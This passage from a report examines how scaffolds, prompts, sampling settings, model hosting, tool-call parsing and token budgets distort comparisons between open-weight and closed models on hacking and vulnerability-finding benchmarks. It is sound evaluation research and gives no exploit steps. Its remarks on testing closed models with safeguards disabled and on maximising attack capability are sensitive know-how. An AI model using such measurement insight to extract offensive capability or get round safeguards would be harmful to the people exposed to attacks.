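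GLM-5.1's large gain may be partly due to working longer, and not only to the wording of the prompt. Its runs cost about $71 each with the detailed prompt, compared with $13 with the minimal one and $24 with the map, while GPT-5.5's cost between $100 and $108 with all three. GLM-5.1 also became less reliable, as the share of its reports that reviewers rejected or couldn't confirm rose from 13% to 28%.

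All of these numbers are rough because each setup was run only twice. With the minimal prompt, a model's result could change by a third from one run to the next. The two models ran in different software, GPT-5.5 in Codex and GLM-5.1 in a very simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and this difference may account for part of the lead in every column. The changes between columns are more trustworthy because each model ran in its own software throughout.

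In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl found that a small model gained the least from splitting one long prompt into a series of shorter ones. When he ran the same security review of a financial web application both ways, the split raised the number of findings from 22 to 43 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 28 to 54 for the open-weight GLM-5, and from 12 to 17 for a small Gemma model. These counts include false alarms, and Nohl adapted the prompts to each model, so they are weaker evidence than Galea Curmi and Wilde's. Still, the small model's modest gain is consistent with Provos's finding that a small version of the open-weight model Qwen couldn't run IronCurtain's workflow at all.

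Moderately capable models may gain the most from a scaffold, because the strongest already do much of what it would add and the weakest can't follow its instructions. This would explain why leading open-weight models, which tend to fall in the middle of the models tested, often gain so much.

Some of this pattern would appear even if a scaffold helped every model equally. Suppose three models solve 90%, 50% and 5% of a set of equally difficult tasks, and a new scaffold multiplies each model's odds of success by 2.7. Their scores rise to 96%, 73% and 12%. The middle model gains 23 points, while the others gain 6 and 7. The gap between the top two falls from 40 points to 23, but the distance between them on CAISI's ability scale hasn't changed. A narrower gap in percentage points therefore doesn't by itself show that a scaffold favours the open-weight model.

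### Comparisons with a score missing

Semgrep, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, wanted to learn how much of a model's performance comes from the scaffold. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested models on one common flaw, in which a user can see someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request. Semgrep's own pipeline lists every place where an application accepts requests and points the model to each one. The open-weight models instead ran in a simple scaffold, with a prompt that described the flaw and suggested a search strategy.

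The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws the model reports. In Semgrep's pipeline, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 4.8 scored 53%. With only a prompt, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 (37%) and with newer versions of Opus (28%). Outside the pipeline, GPT-5.5 scored 20%, probably in Codex, though Semgrep's table marks this as an assumption.

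Semgrep concludes that the scaffold still matters more than the model. Its pipeline raised GPT-5.5's score by 41 points, but Semgrep never ran an open-weight model in it, so its results don't establish how the pipeline affects the gap. If GLM-5.2 gained as much as GPT-5.5, it would score 80% and lead by 19 points. If it gained nothing, it would trail by 22. Semgrep also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, since the winning scaffold is its own product. It warns that the results come from one task, one dataset and one run.

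Hacktron, another security company, did run open-weight models in its own scaffold. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, tested eight models on 15 vulnerabilities in Fider, an application for collecting user feedback, that its maintainers had already fixed. The scoring gave more weight to serious flaws. In Hacktron's scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 89%, DeepSeek V4 69% and GLM-5.2 60%, but GPT-5.5 scored only 49% in Codex. GLM-5.2 in Hacktron's scaffold therefore beats GPT-5.5 in Codex by 11 points, but loses by 29 points when both models use Hacktron's scaffold.

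This shows how misleading an unmatched comparison can be, but one of the four scores is again missing. Pedhapati and colleagues didn't run the open-weight models in a general-purpose scaffold such as Codex, so we don't know how much Hacktron's scaffold improved their scores. Among the closed models, GPT-5.5 gained 40 points over its developer's scaffold, while Opus 4.8 gained only 3, rising from 43% in Claude Code to 46%. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that Opus's safeguards interfered, or that it dismissed real findings.

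### No scaffold suits every model

Cybench contains an early test of whether different models need different scaffolds. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o four scaffolds and counted the tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts. In the standard scaffold, called structured bash, the model wrote its reflections and plan before every command. The action-only scaffold omitted these notes. The third scaffold gave the model an interactive terminal, and the fourth added web search.

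| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 7 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Action only | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Interactive terminal | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Web search | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The best scaffold differed by model. GPT-4o did best in the standard scaffold and worst with the interactive terminal, which was one of Claude's two best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the terminal gave the models more options but was harder to use. The differences are small: Claude solved only one more task in its best scaffolds than in the standard one. Both models were closed.

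Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a larger and more recent test, found the same kind of reversal. It ran closed models in several scaffolds on about 250 security challenges, again counting the best of three attempts.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 47.6% | 44.7% | 2.9 points |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 26.2% | 47.0% | −20.8 points |
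| OpenCode (independent) | 36.8% | 15.5% | 21.3 points |

Opus had its largest lead over Gemini in OpenCode, which comes from neither company, because Gemini lost two thirds of its score there. Gemini did almost as well in Claude Code, a competitor's scaffold, as in Google's own. Evidently, a scaffold with no tie to either developer doesn't necessarily suit both models equally, so it may not be the fairest choice for a matched comparison.

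Open-weight models may also do well in a competitor's scaffold. On ten tasks outside hacking, *AgencyBench* (2026) found that switching from its own general scaffold to Anthropic's improved the open-weight GLM-4.6 by 10.6% and MiniMax-M2 by 8.6%. Their developers may have trained them to work with Anthropic's scaffold. But Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5%, so the switch left both open-weight models further behind it.

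This kind of test is difficult to run for hacking. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws in programs that run on blockchains, included the open-weight GLM-5. But it used all three of its scaffolds with only three models, each of them closed. The other models either didn't run reliably in OpenCode or lacked support in the developers' scaffolds.

Changing the scaffold reorders models more often on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark for reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on one for using websites. The paper recommends that anyone who wants to evaluate the model itself use several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions change.

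### When the scaffold makes the decisions

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case of a scaffold hiding the differences between models in a benchmark about downloading trade data. The task is to fetch records page by page from a deliberately unreliable service, retry after errors, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the result. The benchmark's standard scaffold did all of this automatically, so the models decided little beyond which query to run and when to stop.

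Seven models submitted byte-identical data, and all received perfect accuracy scores. On the benchmark's leaderboard, a simple script without a language model scored 96.8, while Claude and the open-weight Kimi both scored 97.5.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then let the models make the decisions themselves. Four closed models kept their perfect scores, GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero. Llama was the only open-weight model among the seven, so its gap with the best closed models grew from zero to the maximum. The original grading had also hidden some differences, because it checked the format of a submission and the agent's report about it, and gave invented records the same score as correct ones. The full differences appeared only after the researchers changed both the scaffold and the grading.

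But removing the scaffold's help can exaggerate a gap. In an intermediate version, where the scaffold handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. It scored zero without that help because it failed to assemble and submit the data, not because it couldn't deal with an unreliable service.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues turn this into a rule that also applies to hacking tests. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that a benchmark is supposed to measure, and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions that the scaffold leaves to the model. The score is evidence of the model's ability only if

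$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

so that the model makes every decision that the benchmark claims to measure. Semgrep's pipeline chooses where to look, so a high score there shows that a model can recognise a flaw when pointed to the right place. It says little about whether the model could find that place in a large program. Two models that differ only in how well they search could get the same score. For someone who wants to know what an attacker could do with the whole system, however, the combined score is the relevant one.

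### Scaffold or model

Provos writes, "Vulnerability discovery is an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem." Nohl and Semgrep also consider the scaffold more important than the model. Such rankings depend heavily on the models and scaffolds compared. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models using the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another on a programming benchmark. On another benchmark, a change of scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%. But the six models were all near the frontier, so their scores were bound to be close.

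The model looks more important than the scaffold when older models are compared with newer ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same programming scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, while GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold. On banking tasks, *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the choice among three scaffolds only modestly affected the quality of the work.

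Scores on hacking tasks also vary widely when the models are diverse. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software with their detailed prompt, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities ranged from 11.5 to 121. The open-weight GLM-5.3 found the most, while the best closed model in the test, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 105.5. The test didn't include Anthropic's Fable models, and the two leaders ran in different software, so the result doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 is the stronger model. The lowest-scoring models had the same prompt as the leaders, which shows that a good prompt can't make up for a weak model.

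Provos's own results support a weaker claim than his slogan, and he acknowledges that the quality of the model still matters. GLM-5.1 used 27 million tokens per investigation on average, compared with about 10 million for Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet, because it needed more rounds to reach a conclusion. After GLM-5.1 found the eighteen-year-old flaw, Provos used Opus 4.7 to work out how serious the flaw was, because he considered Opus stronger at such detailed analysis. When he set out to rediscover a famous bug in the operating system OpenBSD, he used only Anthropic's models and had to guide Opus by hand.

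Other tests also suggest that scaffolds help models find bugs more than they help them understand what an attacker could do with those bugs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran Mythos Preview and other frontier models in the same scaffold. The other models found many of the same bugs and explained well why they mattered, but stopped before combining them into a working exploit. In Hacktron's test, only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found a subtle flaw that let an attacker take over accounts without logging in. All the open-weight models missed it, as did Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, even with the same scaffold.

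A good scaffold will therefore probably narrow the gap more on tests of finding bugs than on tests of building exploits, such as the upper rungs of ExploitBench. The extra rounds also matter, because with a limit of 10 million tokens per investigation, Opus and Sonnet would typically have finished, while GLM-5.1 would have had little more than a third of the tokens it used on average.

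## Prompts, settings and the hosting of open-weight models

Two evaluators can run the same model in the same scaffold and still get different scores if they use different prompts, sampling settings or hosts. For example, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on high-school competition mathematics and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt Z.ai supplies, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score.

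Such a loss is larger than it looks, because the scores were close to 100%. GLM-5.2 solved 97.8% of the problems on one of the mathematics benchmarks. If that fell by five percentage points, its odds of solving a problem would drop from about 44 to 1 to about 13 to 1. By a rough conversion, that is a drop of about 215 points on CAISI's ability scale. The same conversion gives a gap of 64 points between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on CTF challenges.

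This problem affects hacking tests less, since the grader checks only the flag. But an agent has to format its commands correctly at every turn, because the scaffold can only run commands it can parse.

### Prompts and sampling settings

Exact prompt wording may no longer matter much for simple tests. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Epoch AI expects larger effects on agent tasks, and extra prompting often lowered scores in the NYU study.

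Unequal system prompts are a more obvious confound. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, reports that the platform's open-weight models at first ran without a system prompt, while closed models typically came with their developers' default instructions. One model, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably.

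Sampling settings control how a model picks each token. The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ determines how strongly the choice favours high scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, those probabilities become 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. Close to temperature 0, the model nearly always picks the first token. A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.9, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

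*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) varied these settings and the maximum number of tokens on 50 CTF challenges from NYU CTF Bench, and reported the results for two closed models.

| Setting | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 0 to 1 | most solved at 1.0 (38 of 50) | most solved at 0.6 (21 of 50) |
| Top-p, 0.25 to 1 | most solved at 1.0 (38 of 50) | most solved at 0.9 (21 of 50) |
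| Maximum tokens, 2,048 to 8,192 | most solved at 4,096 (38 of 50) | most solved at 4,096 (20 of 50) |

Shao, Rani and colleagues conclude that high temperature and top-p help, particularly with strong models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 and a limit of 4,096 tokens are the default settings, so Claude's best result is probably the same run counted three times. With most other values of top-p, Claude solved 32 to 34 challenges, four to six fewer than its best, which could be luck. GPT-4.1's results barely changed with temperature or top-p. However, it solved only 10 challenges with a limit of 8,192 tokens, half as many as with 4,096, and that drop is harder to attribute to chance.

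The three open-weight models in the study solved 14, 11 and 4 challenges with the default settings. Better settings might have helped them, but Claude solved 24 more challenges than the best of them, a far larger difference than changing temperature or top-p made for either closed model.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, to misused sampling settings. The company's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering, but nothing enforces these values when someone runs the downloaded model.

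### Reasoning effort and earlier reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much. This setting nearly tripled GPT-5's success rate on CyberGym, so a model could score much lower without it. Epoch AI ran into this problem when it used gpt-oss through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts. One host, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels of effort. Other hosts cut answers short. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA-Diamond properly, and several hosts allowed fewer.

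An agent also needs its earlier reasoning. If the software deletes it after every turn, the agent still has its commands and their output, but not its plan or its reasons for rejecting other approaches. MiniMax (2025) measured the cost for its open-weight model M2:

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 |
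| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |

MiniMax tested its own model and recommends its own service as the remedy. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the company's later technical report also found consistent losses, with some of the largest on software engineering, where the earlier loss was only two points. None of these benchmarks involves hacking, but a hacking run of several hundred turns gives an agent many chances to repeat an idea it has already ruled out.

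Evaluators can delete this reasoning unintentionally. Many programs use OpenAI's Chat Completions format for every model, and MiniMax explains that this format had no way to send earlier reasoning back. Anthropic's format did, but developers mostly used that feature for Claude. An evaluator who uses one format for all models may therefore believe the comparison is matched while removing the reasoning of only some of them.

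### Reminders to continue

Agents often stop before their budget runs out, and an evaluator has to decide whether to prompt them to continue. In April 2026 Noah Lebovic, who writes the blog Dual Use, tested open-weight and closed models on ten unpublished vulnerabilities, with one run per model. When an agent stopped early, it received a reminder to keep going, up to a fixed number of times. Some models used up all their reminders, and others couldn't make progress without continuous prompting.

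GLM-5.1 ranked above Opus 4.6, which was then less than three months old. That would make the lag shorter than AISI and CAISI found, since both put GLM-5.1's successor about level with Opus 4.6. But ten scenarios run once are too few to rank two similar models. If two models each had a 50% chance of solving every scenario, their totals would differ by two or more in about half of all such tests. The ranking of open-weight models is just as uncertain. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) places DeepSeek's V4-Pro below GLM-5.1 on the same scenarios, although V4-Pro approached them differently enough to be useful alongside GLM-5.1.

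A reminder that only tells the model to continue contains no information about the target, so a model that then finds the flaw must already have had the technical skill. An attacker could send the same reminder automatically with a few lines of code. Reminders therefore belong in an estimate of what an attacker could get out of a model. They are harder to justify in a test of how well a model works alone, because such a test also measures persistence.

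Even a bare reminder can hint that there is a vulnerability to find. Every one of Lebovic's scenarios contained one, so it was always right to keep looking. Someone searching real software doesn't know whether anything is left to find, so the same reminder might just produce more false alarms.

ExploitBench's coaching goes beyond a reminder and helps the model plan. It prompts the model to submit partial work and, late in the run, to focus on the strongest capability still within reach. Lee and Brumley keep coaching out of their main results because some models follow such instructions and others ignore them, so scores with coaching would reflect obedience as well as hacking ability.

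The opposite effects on GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly cancel in an average over all the public models. At the middle rung of the ladder, the three open-weight models gained an average of one bug each with coaching, while the average for the five closed models did not change.

The ExploitBench runs behind CAISI's estimate used AutoNudge, the part of Lee and Brumley's software that automatically reminds stalled models to continue. The same rule applied to every model, so the comparison was matched. But in the original study, GPT-5.5 gained nine bugs from coaching and GLM-5.1 gained none. If GLM-5.2 reacts like GLM-5.1, part of GPT-5.5's lead over it in CAISI's results comes from AutoNudge.

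Whether a model needs reminders also depends on its scaffold. In Nohl's tests, a small Qwen model running on a laptop needed no human reminders once it had a suitable scaffold.

### One model, many hosts

A closed model runs on the servers of its developer or a few partners, while any company can host an open-weight model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found 24 providers that offered at least one DeepSeek model in late 2025. List prices were fairly similar, but speed, context length (how much text the model can take in at once), supported formats and error handling varied more. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's name doesn't identify the service a user gets, though they didn't measure whether the providers' answers were equally good.

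Epoch AI found that the choice of provider caused more variation in open models' scores than anything else it examined. The range was widest for GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, where The Decoder reports that scores fell from around 80% at the best of 15 providers to below 40% at the worst. Part of this variation comes from failed requests, which Epoch AI retried up to three times and counted as wrong answers if they still failed. A careful evaluator would notice these failures and run the questions again, but truncated answers and lost settings are easier to miss.

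The differences can be smaller, and hosts can fix them. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) compares hosts of the larger gpt-oss model on a mathematics competition. Eight hosts scored 93.3%, two of them after improving their service, while Google scored 83.3% and Amazon 80.0%.

Epoch AI also found that providers served new models noticeably worse than established ones. Evaluators usually test an open-weight model soon after its release, when hosting faults are most likely. Part of the measured lag behind closed models could therefore disappear if they retested the same weights a few months later.

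Numerical precision is one reason hosts differ. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts the model at 750 billion parameters. These take up about 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 750 at 8 bits, so a host that rounds them to 8 bits needs half as much memory. Rounding slightly changes the score of every possible next token. The model usually still picks the same token, but over a long run it has many chances to pick a different one. *compar:IA* warns that some hosts may use 8 bits or fewer without clearly saying so.

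### Lost tool calls

An open-weight model uses tools through two pieces of software, a chat template and a tool-call parser. The chat template turns the conversation into a single text, with markers showing where each message begins and ends. The parser finds any request to use a tool in the model's reply and passes that request to the scaffold in a form it can read. If either the template or the parser is faulty, a good command may never run.

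vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents a severe case from 2025. vLLM is open-source software for running models, and an engineer used it to send Kimi K2 the 4,000 requests of Moonshot AI's own test. On Moonshot AI's service, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls. On vLLM it made 218, or 17% as many.

The engineer found three causes. vLLM discarded an option that adds the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also converted empty messages into a data structure that the template printed into the conversation as stray code. Finally, the parser rejected calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format. Correcting the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 without any change to the model.

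Even then, 318 of the model's 1,325 attempted calls were invalid, often because it called a tool that wasn't available in that request. An agent with the same failure rate would waste about 72 turns of a 300-turn test. Moonshot AI's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the available tools. The service also corrects old identifiers before they reach the model. A test on the official service therefore measures Kimi K2 together with these repairs, which anyone who downloads the model has to build separately.

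Moonshot AI checks other providers for such faults. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it called Kimi K2's performance inconsistent across providers, and in 2026 it described differences between third-party services and its own as widespread. Moonshot AI has a commercial interest in this claim, but vLLM's figures come from outside the company and are consistent with it.

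In a transcript, a lost tool call can look like the model's mistake. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* sorts failures into those probably caused by the parser, those probably caused by the model, and timeouts. Shao, Rani and colleagues had a language model read the failed CTF runs and explain why they failed, and infrastructure faults were among the rarest reasons it gave. This is only mildly reassuring, because a reader of transcripts may well blame the tested model for a mistake that began in the chat template.

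It is less clear how much hosting affects hacking scores in particular. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to providers instead of through a gateway halved the cost of ExploitBench runs but didn't change capability scores. They tested only the route to the model, so a different host could still have changed the scores.

### How CAISI checks its hosting

CAISI avoids outside hosts by downloading open-weight models and running them on its own cloud servers. For GLM-5.2, it used the 8-bit version (FP8) because Z.ai seems to serve that one. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for context length, reply length, temperature, top-p, system prompt and reasoning effort, and for keeping earlier reasoning. To rule out errors, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. CAISI (2026) used the same procedure for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but checked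 only GPQA-Diamond.

These precautions deal with most of the known faults in settings. The check would catch a badly damaged model but is less sensitive to moderate damage. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. A fault that lowered the score by 4 points could be mistaken for chance variation, yet it would correspond to about 74 points on CAISI's ability scale, more than GLM-5.2's gap with Opus 4.8 on CTF challenges.

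Both checks also consist of single questions, whereas a hacking agent works through hundreds of turns. A single question can't show whether a model loses its reasoning from earlier turns. The model also makes no tool calls, so the checks would miss a broken parser or a template that fails only when the conversation contains earlier tool calls. Two of the three faults in the vLLM case were of this kind. The length of AIME answers does help. Moonshot AI uses an earlier edition of AIME to expose rounding and memory errors that shorter tests miss, but it also runs separate tests of tool calling and of complete programming tasks.

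V4-Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond (90% against 91%) and beat it in mathematics, but was well behind on two agent benchmarks, CTF-Archive (32% against 46%) and PortBench, a programming test (44% against 60%). A hosting fault that affects only agents would produce this pattern, and so would weakness at long tasks. The second explanation is more likely because V4-Pro also trailed on abstract reasoning puzzles (46% against 63%), which don't depend on long tool use. Repeating some of the CTF challenges on DeepSeek's own service would be a more direct check.

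Evaluators can't always host a model themselves. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI released its parameters, and the way the model was hosted limited them to some of their hacking tests. Their estimate of its overall ability is therefore based only on ExploitBench. AISI planned to run its standard tests once the parameters were public.

### What a closed model's interface conceals

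An evaluator can inspect the template, choose the precision and rerun the same parameters years later with an open-weight model, but not with a closed one. *compar:IA* points out that testers can't verify whether an answer comes from the language model alone or whether the developer's system also rewrites requests, passes them to another model or uses tools. Such hidden help would raise the closed model's score and widen the gap with open-weight models. Developers can also change or withdraw a closed model, so a later evaluator may be unable to repeat the test.

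Hidden filters have the opposite effect, since they lower the closed model's score, which makes the gap between it and the open-weight model look smaller. Refusals also cause failures, but they are visible. Pedhapati and colleagues consider concealed restrictions worse for security work, because when a model openly blocks a task, users know they can't use it for that task.

CAISI removed some of this uncertainty by testing Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled, although any reluctance trained into the models remained. Its results therefore compare GLM-5.2 with versions of these models that ordinary users can't get. An attacker limited to the public versions might find the closed models' advantage smaller than in CAISI's results.

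## Token budgets, repeated attempts and cost

An evaluator has to limit how long an agent runs, and a run that ends without the flag counts as a failure even if the agent was one command away from it. Changing the limit changes the scores, and a higher limit helps some models more than others.

### Success as a curve

To see what a limit does, an evaluator can let every run continue for a long time and record when each success came. If run $i$ finds the flag after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the share of $N$ runs that would have succeeded under a limit of $B$ tokens is

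$$S(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le B)$$

where each term is 1 if the run succeeded within $B$ tokens and 0 otherwise. A benchmark score at a fixed limit is one point on this curve. If the curve is flat at that point, the limit cost the model nothing. If the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound.

Token limits used to matter less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered software tasks in general and not only hacking, found that the performance of most models of the time levelled off far below their token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* dates the change in hacking to November 2025. AISI and Irregular each ran older and newer models on some of their private tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when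 the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The newer models gained more from the larger budgets than the older ones did.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain required more extra tokens than the last. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens took five times as many extra tokens as going from 5 to 10 million, for about the same gain. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely. The curves also partly reflect the scaffold, because AISI gave the agents compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary.

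Low token limits hurt performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long tasks take a skilled human with the fewest tokens that any tested model needed to solve them. A task that takes the human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed the range "The Last Ones" until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens, so failing to complete it with 10 million is weak evidence that a model lacks the skills.

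### Which models gain from longer runs

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied token budgets across seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, all in the same scaffold, with ten runs per task. In half of the runs, the agent learned whether each submitted answer was correct. For hacking, they reused AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and for five models on "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million. On both hacking benchmarks, the agents learned when they had succeeded.

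To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and scaled it up to a tenfold increase:

$$g = \frac{S(B_{\max}) - S(B_{\max}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They called growth weak if $g$ was below one percentage point. On the CTF tasks, $g$ was above that threshold for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so even this budget was too small to measure the most they could do. On the range, three of the five models were still improving. Sonnet 4.5 had stalled early in the attack, and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average. Newer models solved more of the CTF tasks, solved them more consistently, and used fewer tokens on the ones they could solve.

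All of these models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the study can't show how much open-weight models gain from long runs. Open-weight models may behave like closed models from several months earlier and gain less than the newest ones, but this is only a guess by analogy.

If the guess is right, a low token limit understates the closed models' lead. Suppose a closed model solves 42% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points each time the budget doubles, while an open-weight model solves 40% and gains 2 points. An evaluator who stops at 2.5 million tokens will report a gap of 2 points. At 50 million tokens, 4.3 doublings later, the scores are 64% and 49%, and the gap is 15 points.

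A low token limit can also exaggerate the closed model's lead. Suppose the open-weight model can solve all the same tasks but needs three times as many tokens, about the ratio between GLM-5.1 and Anthropic's models in Provos's tests of IronCurtain. Its curve has the same shape as the closed model's but lies 1.6 doublings further to the right. If each doubling of the token budget adds 5 points, the open-weight model trails by 8 points while both curves are rising and catches up once they flatten.

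There is some evidence that low token limits can hide closed models' lead on long tasks. In AISI's runs of "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It fell behind Opus 4.6 only after step 11, so a test with a much lower limit would have missed Opus's advantage. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of its software security tasks. The closed models used up the time on 23.3% of tasks and the open-weight models on only 4.6%. More time would do little for an agent that stops early on its own, unless the scaffold also prompts it to continue. The closed models' failures also came closer to success. Of their 1,298 rejected exploits, 85 crashed the program but in the wrong place or in the wrong way, compared with 9 of the open-weight models' 2,179.

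However, AISI found no effect of the token limit on its lag estimate for narrow tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt and used its full set of 96 tasks instead of 70, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against a low limit as the explanation for the lag of four to five months on these tasks.

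The check is fairly coarse, because a modest shift wouldn't change which closed model is the closest match. It also doesn't show whether the gap to the newest models changed. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 could gain equally from a larger budget while Mythos Preview gains more.

AISI's time horizons suggest that this distance does grow. Raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. As a rough illustration, AISI's doubling time at 2.5 million tokens is 4.7 months, which would make a closed model's horizon 1.8 times that of a closed model released four months earlier. If the trend is 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, the ratio rises to 2.6, so the same four-month lag corresponds to a larger difference in capability.

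### Rerunning one side's failures

Increasing the budget for only one model distorts the comparison much more crudely. Lyptus raised its time horizon estimate for the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, and The Decoder reports that the model's budget grew from 2 million to 10 million tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed.

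Comparing GPT-5.3 Codex's new figure with other models' old ones would be misleading. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's original horizon for Opus 4.6 as 3.2 hours, about the same as GPT-5.3 Codex's original 3.1 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex's rerun figure would make its horizon appear more than three times that of an equally capable competitor. The same mistake would raise GLM-5's lag from 5.7 months to nearly 16, at Lyptus's rate of progress. Lyptus avoids this mistake by quoting the lag alongside the 3.1-hour figure, but a reader who combines the two headline numbers would make it.

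Rerunning only the failures adds a bias of its own, because a failed task gets another chance while a lucky success stands. Some of the 7.4-hour increase might therefore have appeared with no extra tokens at all. To see how much, suppose that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with horizon $H$ then solves a task of length $L$ with probability $H/(H+L)$. If a second attempt is independent of the first, the model fails both with probability

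$$\left(\frac{L}{H+L}\right)^2$$

This equals one half when $L = (1+\sqrt{2})H$, or about $2.4H$. A second attempt at the original budget would therefore raise a horizon of 3.1 hours to 7.5. That estimate is probably too high, since a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Still, it shows that the published increase can't be attributed to the token budget alone. Rerunning the failures at 2 million tokens as well would separate the effect of the token budget from that of the second attempt.

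*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of code-breaking, avoided this bias by rerunning its strongest model, Mythos 5, on the whole benchmark with 16 hours per task instead of 2. The extra time mainly helped the model build and run attacks it could already identify. No other model had the longer limit, so the 16-hour score is useful for studying Mythos 5 but not for measuring its lead over the others.

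### Repeated attempts

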